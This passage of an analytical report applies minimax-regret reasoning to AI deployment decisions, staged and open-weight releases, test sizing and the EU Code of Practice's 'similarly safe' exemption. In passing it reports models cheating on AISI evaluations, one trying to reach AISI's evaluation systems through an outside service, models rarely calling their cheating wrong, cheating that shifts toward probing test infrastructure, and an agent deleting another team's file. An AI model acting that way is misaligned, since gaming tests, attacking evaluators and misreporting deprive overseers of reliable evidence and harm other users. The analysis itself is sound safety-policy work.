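Many cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a model has a million potential users and, if it is unsafe, one user in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe with it. A full release would reach about ten such people, so a catastrophe would be almost certain. Releasing the model to a random 10 per cent of users would carry a 63 per cent risk, and releasing it to 1 per cent a risk of about 10 per cent. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the best share of users to release to falls from 25 to about 4 per cent. A staged release therefore protects much less against a few dangerous users than against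 ordinary errors, which grow in proportion to use.

### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what share of users get the model or when the release ends. Suppose that over two years, a release would produce a gain of 1 unit a month if the model is safe and a loss of 3 units a month if it isn't.

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, and would notice the harm and withdraw the model within two months, the worst loss is 6. The possible gain is 24, so deploying to everyone is better than withholding. If the developer publishes the weights and people keep using them, the worst loss is 72, and the developer should withhold them. The same evidence about a model can therefore lead a developer using minimax regret to host it but not publish its weights.

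The advantage of hosting disappears if the harm happens all at once or nobody notices it. Withholding the weights can be temporary, since the developer can still publish them after more tests.

In theory, a developer could still decide at random whether to publish the weights. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, it would publish them with a probability of 25 per cent, but a regulator would struggle to justify that gamble to the public.

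Forbidding coin tosses doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rule can get its randomness from the data instead. For example, it could publish the weights only if the last digit of a test score is 0 or 1. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that such rules can come arbitrarily close to the performance of a randomised rule, but consider them unattractive and unnatural. Such a rule can reject a model after one set of results and accept it after worse ones. A release policy for weights should therefore also require that better results never make publication less likely.

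### Squaring the regret

A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 has the same expected regret as losing 1 for certain. Someone worried about severe harm may want the large loss to count for more.

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) proposes squaring the regret before averaging it over possible samples. This mean-square regret equals the square of the expected regret plus the variance of the regret, so it penalises rules whose regret varies a lot from sample to sample.

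Squaring the regret lowers the best probability of publishing by coin toss. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, it falls from 25 to 10 per cent, and with a loss of 100 it falls from 1 to 0.01 per cent. But squaring doesn't change the best split for a known range, because that split makes the regret equal in both states, so the squared regrets are equal too.

With noisy data, the difference is greater. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 100 cases and fails in 99, where a success is worth 1, a failure costs 1 and the status quo gives 0. A planner who follows the average treats everyone. If one success had been a failure, the planner would treat no one. Under minimax mean-square regret, the share is 54 per cent in the first case and 46 per cent in the second. It is

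share = exp(2.46t)/(exp(2.46t) + 1),

where t is the estimated net benefit divided by its standard error.

This stability comes with higher average regret. In another example, the treatment has a true benefit of 1, and the planner sees a single estimate with a standard error of 1. A planner who follows the sign of the estimate has a 16 per cent chance of losing the whole benefit. The new rule reduces the chance of losing more than 95 per cent of it to 1.4 per cent, but raises the average regret from 0.16 to 0.21.

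Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, extend the rule to evidence from a different population, using what this reference calls a transport bound. The formula is the same, except that the 2.46 shrinks as the bound grows relative to the standard error. We can apply this formula to model B from the running example, whose measured rate of 10 per cent is 2 points worse than break-even, with a standard error of 2.12 points.

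| Transport bound | Share under expected regret (straight-line or threshold rule) | Share under mean-square regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 9% |
| 3 points | 0% | 24% |
| 10 points | 40% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% |

Squaring regret makes the decision maker more willing to deploy here, even though B's result is bad. A wider bound moves the share towards one half. Kitagawa and colleagues call this caution, but it applies to both errors, because a large missed gain counts as much as a large harm. The method also assumes that gains and losses could be equally large, which is not true when the harm is severe.

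The rule also always deploys to some users, however bad the results are. If one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, limiting deployment to a tiny share of users doesn't prevent it. Mean-square regret is useful for someone who dislikes depending on the luck of a sample, but it is a poor remedy for catastrophic risk.

### Making losses count for more than gains

A concave welfare function gives each further unit of loss more weight than the last. Suppose the status quo yields a welfare of 10 and the new model could yield anything from 1 to 20. If every unit counts equally, the largest gain is 10 and the largest loss is 9, so a decision maker who must choose all or nothing deploys the model. On a logarithmic scale, the largest gain is 0.7 and the largest loss is 2.3, so the same decision maker withholds it. If the decision maker can split deployment between the status quo and the new model,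 the new model's share falls only from 53 to 36 per cent.

If the worst possible welfare is 0, the loss in log welfare is infinite and no gain could justify full deployment. But a third of users could still get the model, because average welfare would then stay well above zero. A concave welfare function therefore matters most when the model can't be released to only some users. Manski writes that in the x-pox case he would probably choose a function that falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero.

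Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, study how such functions affect decisions based on a trial of the new treatment itself. Each patient's treatment either succeeds or fails, and the planner already knows the old treatment's success rate. Using the logarithm of the success rate hardly changes the minimax-regret rule. With a much more sharply curved function, −exp(1/x) for a success rate x, the planner never gives the new treatment to everyone, even if it succeeds for every patient in a huge trial.

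This happens because even a treatment with a success rate close to zero has a tiny chance of producing a perfect trial, and as the success rate approaches zero, the loss of welfare grows faster than that chance shrinks. The result holds only if success rates can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the decision again depends on where the range ends. A planner who could rule out rates below 1 per cent might treat everyone after a good enough trial.

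Manski and Tetenov see signs of strong risk aversion in public attitudes to medicine, such as the maxim "First, do no harm". A regulator who shares this attitude can write it into the welfare function, where others can see and dispute it. Significance tests are a cruder form of caution. In Manski and Tetenov's calculations for trials with more than ten patients, the maximum regret of a rule based on a 5 per cent test was typically about five times that of the minimax-regret rule.

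### Whose regret?

All these calculations use a single measure of welfare, but the developer often takes much of the gain while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose the new model's rate of bad behaviour is between 0 and 14 per cent, and each instance does 200 units of harm. The developer earns 4 units per task and bears a tenth of the harm.

| Whose welfare counts | Net benefit per task | Range | All-or-nothing choice | Share |
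|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 4 − 20p | 1.2 to 4 | Deploy | 100% |
| Other people's | −180p | −25.2 to 0 | Withhold | 0% |
| Everyone's | 4 − 200p | −24 to 4 | Withhold | 14% |

The developer's net benefit from deploying is positive across the whole range, so it can truthfully report that deploying carries no regret. Better evidence within this range would not change its choice, but making it pay for more of the harm would. If the only options were full deployment and none, it would withhold the model once it had to pay for more than about 29 per cent of the harm.

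Liability has a limit, though, because bankruptcy caps a company's losses at what it owns without capping the harm to the public. Suppose a developer with 5 billion dollars in assets could earn another 10 billion from a release that could also do 500 billion dollars of damage. The developer can lose at most 5 billion, so it deploys even if the law makes it liable for all the damage, although society's worst loss is fifty times the gain.

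Developers can also be too cautious. If customers gained 30 per task beyond what they paid, and the developer were liable for all of the harm, the developer's range would still be −24 to 4 and it would withhold. Society's range would be 6 to 34, so withholding would make society worse off whatever the true rate was.

Manski sees a political advantage in shares, because groups that want opposite policies can settle on a share in between. The developer and the public in the table might agree on a share near 14 per cent. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the two can't compromise on a share, so who makes the decision matters much more.

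Leaving the choice to individual customers may not help either. In the x-pox example, people who choose for themselves all take the treatment that is more likely to work, so nobody is protected if it fails. Similarly, if customers each think a new AI model is probably better, they could all switch to it, and a fault in that model would then affect all of them.

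## A worked decision, and what testing the new model adds

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model and nobody has run AISI's cheating test on it. The five evaluated models and their rates are real.

This example uses an invented tolerance of 10 per cent, so deploying is right if the new model's true rate is below that. The true rate is the rate that AISI's test would show after unlimited runs, which leaves aside, for now, how the test differs from real use. The transport bounds are also invented. They are 3 percentage points for a model from the same developer and 8 points for a model from another. Regret is in percentage points, so deploying a model with a true rate of 12 per cent, 2 points above the tolerance, has a regret of 2.

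### From five rates to a share of users

Adding and subtracting the transport bound from each of the five rates listed by The Next Web gives a range for the new model.

| Evaluated model | Measured rate | Transport bound | Range for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 8 points | 6.1 to 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8 points | 3.4 to 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 8 points | 4.6 to 20.6% |
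| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 3 points | 6.1 to 12.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 3 points | 4.8 to 10.8% |

The highest lower bound is 6.1 per cent, from both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, and the lowest upper bound is 10.8 per cent, from Mythos Preview. So if the rates are exact, the new model's rate lies between these bounds.

At best, the new model is 3.9 points below the tolerance, and at worst it is 0.8 points above. If Anthropic must deploy to everyone or no one, it deploys, because 3.9 is more than 0.8. If it can split users between the new model and the old one, it assigns 3.9/(3.9 + 0.8), or 83 per cent, of them to the new model.

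Leaving out Mythos Preview raises the upper end to 12.1 per cent and lowers the share to 65 per cent. Leaving out any one of the others changes nothing.

### Wider transport bounds

The 3-point bound covers the differences between models from the same developer in AISI's test, but several pairs in Gray Swan's test differ by more. The next table doubles both bounds, then sets them to 55 points, the gap between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's results.

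| Bound for same developer, other developer | Range | All-or-nothing choice | Its largest regret | Share | Largest regret at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 points | 6.1 to 10.8% | Deploy | 0.8 | 83% | 0.7 |
| 6 and 16 points | 3.1 to 13.8% | Deploy | 3.8 | 64% | 2.5 |
| 55 points for all | 0 to 62.8% | Withhold | 10 | 16% | 8.4 |

Doubling the bounds moves both ends of the range outward by 3 points, so the midpoint stays at 8.45 per cent and the all-or-nothing choice does not change. However, the largest regret of deploying to everyone rises almost fivefold.

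The 55-point row is a stress test rather than an estimate, because the gap comes from Gray Swan's ordinary tasks, while AISI tests models with hacking exercises. In one Gray Swan task, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A 55-point gap on such tasks doesn't show that two models could differ by that much on hacking exercises.

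Anthropic doesn't need an exact bound to make an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose the bound for other developers is always 8/3 times the bound for the same developer. Deploying is then certain to be right if the same-developer bound is at most 2.2 points, and it remains the minimax-regret choice up to 12.2 points. Anthropic's staff could disagree about whether the same-developer bound is 4 or 10 points and still agree to deploy.

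### Adding sampling error

If the runs are independent, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points. With five models, the correction for sampling error uses 99 per cent intervals, which extend 2.58 standard errors either side of the measured rate. For Mythos Preview, this adds 3.2 points to the transport bound of 3 points and raises the upper end of its range from 10.8 to 14.0 per cent.

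| Bound for same developer, other developer | Widened range | All-or-nothing choice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 points | 2.7 to 14.0% | Deploy | 65% |
| 6 and 16 points | 0 to 17.0% | Deploy | 59% |
| 55 points for all | 0 to 66.0% | Withhold | 15% |

Sampling error matters most when the transport bounds are small. It cuts the share by 18 percentage points in the first row and by only 1 in the last.

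Independence is doubtful because all five models probably attempted many of the same exercises more than once. If clustering tripled the standard errors, as Miller found on a reading test, the range in the first row would be 0 to 20.3 per cent. The share would fall to 49 per cent, and the all-or-nothing choice would change to withholding.

The straight-line rule gives different answers again. It uses only the nearest model, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are equally near to the new one. Under this rule, Anthropic would deploy to 87 per cent of users if it used Mythos Preview, 65 per cent if it used Opus 4.7 and 76 per cent if it used their plain average. Before the results are known, all three versions have the same largest regret, 1.5 points, or half the transport bound. Anthropic should therefore choose the version before it looks at the rates, so that no one can pick the one that gives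 the share they want.

### A few runs of the new model

Anthropic could also run the test on the new model. A direct test needs no transport bound, so its only error on this test is sampling error. Ishihara and Kitagawa's formula then gives a largest regret of about 0.17 standard errors, because there is no bias. For n runs and a true rate near 10 per cent, the standard error is 30/√n percentage points, and the largest regret is about 5.1/√n points.

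With a transport bound of 5 points, even unlimited runs of the evaluated models leave a largest regret of 2.5 points, half the bound. A direct test of the new model does equally well when 5.1/√n equals 2.5, which takes about five runs. The standard error is larger if the true rate is further from zero, and at its maximum, when the rate is 50 per cent, the test needs 12 runs.

The normal approximation is poor for so few runs, but an exact calculation is easy. Take the rule "deploy if none of seven runs involves cheating". A model with a true rate of p passes with probability (1 − p)⁷. If p is above 10 per cent, the expected regret is

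(p − 0.1) × (1 − p)⁷.

If p is above 10 per cent, the regret comes from deploying a bad model. It is largest when p is 21 per cent, where the model passes 19 per cent of the time and the expected regret is 2.1 points. If p is below 10 per cent, the regret comes from withholding a good model and never exceeds about 1.5 points. The largest regret with seven runs is therefore 2.1 points, which is below the 2.5 that would remain with unlimited evidence from other models. With six runs it would be 2.7, so seven is the smallest number of runs that brings it below 2.5.

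| Transport bound | Largest regret from unlimited runs of other models | Direct runs needed, normal approximation | Direct runs needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| 5 points | 2.5 points | 5 | 7 |
| 3 points | 1.5 points | 12 | 17 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 27 | 28 |

The exact column is for a developer that deploys to all users or none after the direct test. With other models' results, however, the developer has to split users to reach half the transport bound. If it can also split users after the direct test, six runs are enough for a bound of 5 points. It would deploy to about 82 per cent of users after six clean runs and to no one otherwise.

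Seven runs are a very weak test, since a model with twice the tolerated rate would pass about one time in five. Yet in the worst case they do as well as unlimited evidence from other models, which shows how little such evidence guarantees when the models are 5 points apart. Evaluated models with rates far from 10 per cent, however, could settle the deployment decision without any direct runs.

The runs must also be independent, so the tester should draw seven different exercises at random. Gray Swan's test repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so it would count as fewer independent runs than the total number it performs.

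A few runs are useful mainly for catching large surprises. A model that cheats 40 per cent of the time has only a 3 per cent chance of seven clean runs. But seven clean runs hardly help to distinguish between the two ends of the worked case's narrow range, because a model that cheats 6.1 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of producing them and one that cheats 10.8 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance.

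Larger direct tests can reduce the largest regret more than a narrow range does, and using both reduces it further. If Anthropic must deploy fully or not at all, the range of 6.1 to 10.8 per cent alone gives a largest regret of 0.8 points. A direct test of 100 runs alone gives about 0.6. If Anthropic uses both, and deploys only if the model cheats in at most 10 of the runs, the largest regret is about 0.4.

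### How large a test is enough?

Medical researchers usually choose the size of a trial so that a significance test will probably detect a given difference. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, propose basing it on regret instead, with enough patients for some treatment rule to come within ε of the best possible welfare, whatever the treatments' true effects are. The planner sets ε, for example as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

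They calculated exact answers for two treatments that each either succeed or fail. The plain comparison in the next table gives every patient the treatment with more successes, or splits patients equally if the two tie.

| Largest regret accepted | Patients per treatment, plain comparison | With a 5% significance test | With a 1% significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
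| 3 points | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 15 points | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The deployment case needs only 28 runs to limit the largest regret to 1 point. This is partly because the tolerance is known, which leaves only one unknown rate, and partly because estimates of rates near 10 per cent have smaller standard errors than those near 50 per cent.

A conventional trial can be large and still lead to poor decisions. By the usual formula, a trial needs 309 patients per treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Manski and Tetenov found that choosing a treatment from such a trial with a 5 per cent significance test gives a maximum regret of 3.4 points. Simply choosing the treatment with the better results gives a lower maximum regret with only 17 patients per treatment. The significance test does worse because it too often rejects a better treatment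 when the improvement is smaller than the 10 points the trial was designed to detect.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, applies the idea to a trial that compared removing lymph nodes with observation in melanoma patients. Its designers accepted a 17 per cent chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which amounts to a regret of 0.85 points. After allowing for the harm of a common side effect, Manski and Tetenov found that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret to that level, compared with the 1,939 the trial enrolled.

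*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* comes to a similar conclusion without using regret. When this case study reduced the sample from a completed trial, the main result became less likely to be statistically significant, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed.

A small trial can be sufficient on average and still mislead in a particular case. A developer that deploys many models can expect its mistakes to even out to some extent, but a regulator who approves only one model has no other decisions to offset a mistake, and may reasonably ask for a smaller ε.

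### What delay costs

Users keep the old model while the new one is tested. Suppose a perfect test would reveal the new model's true rate but take six weeks, and the model will be useful for 26 weeks before something replaces it. If its rate is at the best end of the first range, 6.1 per cent, waiting causes a regret of 3.9 × 6/26, or 0.9 points. Deploying to everyone immediately has a maximum regret of 0.8 points, so minimax regret favours it over waiting six weeks, even for a perfect test.

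For a developer that can split users, there is a simple limit. Let U be the largest gain, |L| the worst loss and f the fraction of the model's useful life that the test takes. Waiting costs at most fU, while the best split has a largest regret of U|L|/(U + |L|). Waiting is therefore better if

f < |L|/(U + |L|).

The right-hand side is the share of users who would have kept the old model.

| Range without a direct test | Longest worthwhile wait, all or nothing | Longest worthwhile wait, splitting users |
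|---|---|---|
| 6.1 to 10.8% | 5.3 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 3.1 to 13.8% | 14.3 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| 0 to 62.8% | 26 weeks | 21.9 weeks |

If a successor arrives after two months instead of six, all these limits fall by about two-thirds. Short tests are easy to justify either way, because a one-week delay raises the largest regret of the 100-run test by less than 0.1 points.

The developer may not have to wait. It could give the new model to 83 per cent of users during the six-week test and then move everyone to whichever model is better. The largest regret would be 0.7 × 6/26, or about 0.15 points, compared with 0.9 for waiting. This works only if the developer can withdraw the model and if harm grows in proportion to use. For published weights, or a model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week, the test has to come first.

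Tests also take money and staff time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability evaluations, and reports that cheating adds to this work and delays reliable results. Asking the model about its cheating is not an adequate substitute for this review, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Testing carries some risk as well. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

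How much to spend on testing depends on how many people the decision affects. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* calculates the best trial size from a Bayesian prior, the costs of the trial and the number of future patients. In its example, no trial is worth running for fewer than about 3,000 patients, and above that the best size grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients. By the same rule, a developer with four times as many users should run about twice as many tests. The 3,000-patient threshold depends on a prior that already strongly favours the new treatment, so it does not justify a small customer deploying an unfamiliar model untested. Such a customer could instead rely on tests of the same model by its developer or an outside tester.

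### Rare harms

A tolerance of 10 per cent is reasonable when a failure is only a nuisance. If one failure does a thousand or a million times as much harm as a successful task does good, the break-even rate is far lower. The next table shows how many test runs a developer needs if it deploys only after a test with no failures and wants the largest regret to be at most a quarter of the possible gain.

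| Break-even rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 71 |
| 0.1% | about 720 |
| 1 in a million | about 720,000 |

The number of test runs needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm, because the test must be long enough to have a fair chance of including a failure. Suppose the break-even rate is one in a million and the model passes a test of 475 runs without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would pass the same test 62 per cent of the time, and the expected harm from deploying it would be about 1,000 times the benefit of deploying a safe model.

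Results from other models help even less. A transport bound of 1 percentage point, which is very tight compared with Gray Swan's results, is 10,000 times the break-even rate. The monitor also becomes a problem, since wrongly flagging 1 run in 1,000 would produce about 720 false alarms in 720,000 runs.

Testers can search for such failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. A search can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but it doesn't give a failure rate to compare with the break-even point. A capability test may be more useful, since a model that can't carry out the harmful task has a failure rate of zero.

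### What a direct test leaves open

Testing the new model removes the transport bound but not the gap between the test and real use. Manski and Tetenov consider a trial that could recruit only part of the population that will get the treatment. If a fraction κ of that population could not be recruited, and no assumption links their outcomes to those of the rest, the limit on regret grows by up to κ times the range of possible outcomes. Recruiting more people from the same part of the population doesn't reduce this extra term.

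In the worked case, suppose 5 per cent of the new model's tasks are of a kind the test omits, and unlimited runs show that the model cheats in 8 per cent of the others. Its overall rate is then at least 0.95 × 8, or 7.6 per cent, and could be as high as 12.6 per cent if it cheats in every omitted task. Minimax regret therefore gives the new model to 48 per cent of users, even though the direct test had no sampling error and its result was below the 10 per cent tolerance. To be sure of an overall rate below 10 per cent, Anthropic would need a rate below about 5.3 per cent on the tasks in the test.

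Cheating that the monitor misses could matter as much. AISI checked its monitor against cheating that staff had found by hand, but still describes its rates as lower bounds. If the monitor missed one cheating run in five, a figure invented for this example, dividing each rate by 0.8 would move the original range from 6.1–10.8 to 9.6–12.8 per cent. The share would fall from 83 to 12 per cent, and the all-or-nothing choice would change to withholding. A direct test with the same monitor would also miss one cheating run in five, so a measured rate of 8.5 per cent would mean a true rate of 10.6 per cent.

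These gaps also apply to evidence from other models, on top of the transport bound, so they are no reason to prefer that evidence. But they do limit how much a developer should spend on extra runs. Once the standard error is well below the remaining gap, the money is better spent on hand-checking a sample of runs or testing the model on tasks that customers give it.

Whether a model passes can also depend on the test's instructions. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, a model that cheated at the average rates Kouremetis found would fail under the ordinary instructions (33.0 per cent) and pass under the strictest (8.5 per cent). The cheating that remained under stricter instructions shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Anthropic would have to test its new model with the instructions its customers are likely to use.

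## Rules that let one model's evidence stand for another's

Some rules already let a developer skip tests on a new product because it resembles an earlier one. The EU has such a rule for advanced AI models, AI companies have their own versions, and nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market this way. Each rule depends on a transport assumption, that evidence about the earlier product also applies to the new one, but this assumption is seldom explicit in the rule's text.

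### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

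One chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out when a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Every provider must consider four of these risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new model could therefore count as similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Separate comparisons are sensible because a model's results on one kind of safety test are often a poor guide to its results on another.

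A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment. The provider must have judged the model's risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The provider also needs "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", and there must be no other good reason to think the risks are unacceptable.

The provider then has to show three things about the new model.

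| What the provider must show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| It foresees no "materially different" way for the new model to cause the harm | Nobody has thought of the new way yet |
| The new model's scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's | The new model is no more capable but behaves worse |
| It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially | The provider hasn't looked for the difference |

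The transport assumption is one-sided. In the notation used for rates of bad behaviour, it is

p ≤ p_ref + a small allowance,

where p_ref is the reference model's rate. The new model may be much safer than the reference model, but not much more dangerous.

This assumption is strongest for harms that require skill. If the reference model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, a less capable model with the same safeguards probably can't either. The assumption is weaker for cheating or deception, because AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. The provider must account for known differences in such tendencies, but a provider that has never tested the new model for deception doesn't know of any.

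The benchmark condition also normally excludes the hardest case, a developer's most capable model yet, because that model will score higher than every possible reference model. The provision is therefore mainly useful for smaller or cheaper models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. But models of the same generation can behave differently, as the two Gemini 4 models did in Gray Swan's cheating test.

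The benchmark condition sets only an upper limit, so the easiest reference model to use is the most capable one with acceptable risks, which may not be the nearest. Suppose one company made all the models in the running example. The new model scores 54 on the capability index, so the company could not use A, which scores 50, as the reference unless the difference were immaterial. It could use C, which scores 59, if it had found C's risks acceptable, even though B is closer to the new model (3 units away instead of 5).

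As an exception, a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference model without having been through the full assessment. The provider must still have visibility into it and no reason to think it unsafe, but the absence of known problems is weak evidence about rare harms. If p_ref is uncertain, showing that the new model is no worse than the reference model doesn't put a known limit on p.

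### How close is close enough?

The new model's benchmark scores must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. Samwald and colleagues don't say how large a margin counts as negligible. They let providers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk, and tell them to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

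The size of the margin matters a lot. Suppose the provider uses ten independent benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and both models answer about half the questions correctly. The difference between their scores on one benchmark then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

| Margin allowed on each benchmark | Chance that an equally capable model passes all ten | Chance that a model 2.2 points better on each passes all ten |
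|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 2.2 points | 18% | 0.1% |
| 4.5 points | 79% | 18% |

With no margin, chance differences in scores would almost always lead the provider to reject a new model that is only as capable as the reference model. With a margin of 4.5 points, the provider would usually accept that model but would sometimes accept a more capable one too. Longer benchmarks would reduce both errors. Requiring the new model to score clearly below the reference model would rule out nearly all equally capable models.

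The published wording also varies slightly. The web copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies that the benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. This helps because a single general score could hide a large gain in, say, hacking. The web copy omits architecture from the list of differences to consider.

### What the provider can skip

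If a model qualifies for a given risk, the provider does not have to commission an independent outside evaluation of that risk. After release, the provider also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards.

If the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. A provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model.

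A provider exempt from outside evaluation must still run its own evaluations, identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and give the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. Customers and independent researchers may see much less evidence about the model than the regulator does.

Refusing the exemption only means more testing, so the harm from a wrongful refusal is delay. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If outside evaluators started only after the developer had finished everything else, a 20-day evaluation would add four weeks.

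In the running example, a model that never misbehaves gains 4 per task over the old one, and the break-even misbehaviour rate is 8 per cent. If the model will be useful for 26 weeks, waiting four weeks for the outside evaluation loses at most 4 × 4/26, or about 0.6 per task averaged over the 26 weeks. Suppose the evaluation would reveal the true rate, and the developer must release to everyone or no one in the meantime. Under minimax regret, the developer should skip the evaluation only if the worst credible net loss from deploying is below 0.6 per task, so the worst credible rate can be at most about 9.2 per cent. If the reference model's rate is 6 per cent, the transport bound can be at most 3.2 points.

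For a severe harm, the worst loss would be far larger than 0.6, and a few weeks' delay would be a small loss by comparison. Yet the exemption applies only to systemic risks, which are severe. The exemption is defensible where the new model clearly lacks a dangerous ability, but similar benchmark scores alone are a poor reason to skip an outside check for catastrophic harm.

The rest of the chapter gives little weight to wrongly withholding a model. Providers may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and the criteria for acceptability don't include the benefits of release. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking. The exemption is one of the few places where they allow for the cost of testing.

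### Good news stays within the company

The Code assumes a provider has enough visibility into its own models. For another company's model, the provider needs all the information a full risk assessment would require, including the model's parameters. A competitor would rarely share this information, and even a model with downloadable weights might not qualify, because its developer may not have published enough about its training and safeguards.

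This restriction is about access to information, since a provider that can't inspect a competitor's model has little basis for claiming that there are no important differences between that model and its own. Still, a company's own models aren't always the best guide, as the gap between Google's models in Gray Swan's test showed.

An accident with another company's model can require a provider to update its own report, but that model's good test results will seldom reduce the provider's work. A provider has to update its report if it has good reason to think its safety case is materially undermined, and Samwald and colleagues list serious incidents and near misses with "a similar model" among the possible reasons. For this purpose, a provider can judge similarity from public information, so a competitor's model can count.

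This rule treats the upper transport bound more cautiously than the lower one. That is reasonable if bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour, and it may be right for severe harms even if it doesn't. However, a small developer with no earlier models can't benefit from the evidence that larger companies have already paid for.

Another rule in the chapter does use competitors' models. A provider doesn't have to meet the cybersecurity commitment, which includes protecting the weights from theft, if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free. Applying the rule requires only a comparison of capabilities, although a single ranking could miss a narrow skill at which the provider's model is better.

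### When the reference model loses its status

If a reference model stops qualifying, perhaps because of an incident, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. The example above assumes that the new model's useful life is also six months, so the missing evaluation might arrive when the model is about to be replaced.

A provider that finds a model's risks unacceptable during the six months must still restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. But the outside evaluation is one of the main ways the provider might discover that the risks are unacceptable.

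Small differences can also add up. If each new model may be 1 point worse than its reference model, and each becomes the reference for the next, the tenth could be 10 points worse than the original. Samwald and colleagues don't expressly forbid such chains. A strict reading could rule them out, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped part of it arguably hasn't. The AI Office could remove the doubt by requiring every comparison to go back to a model that outside evaluators have tested.

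Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

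In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews reported on the first test of these powers (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

The provision on similar models appears unchanged. The European Commission says it will review the Code at least every two years, but its guidance, last updated on 20 July 2026, mentions no revision.

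The power to recall a model is useful if the model is hosted but does little once its weights are published. Fines make the developer bear some of the harm to others, but the maximum fine depends on turnover. A developer with €10 billion in sales would face a fine of at most €300 million, even if the damage came to €30 billion.

### What counts as a new model?

Developers change their models constantly, so they need a rule for when an old assessment no longer applies. Under the Code, a provider must reassess a model if further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A material change in how people use the model can also require reassessment, as can evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

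Companies also have their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 as the versions in force in November 2025. These versions had different rules for reassessment.

| Company | What led to a new assessment in the 2025 version | When an earlier one could stand |
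|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, since the last full assessment | The model was below both limits |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a major change in how people could use a model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Existing reports still covered the update |
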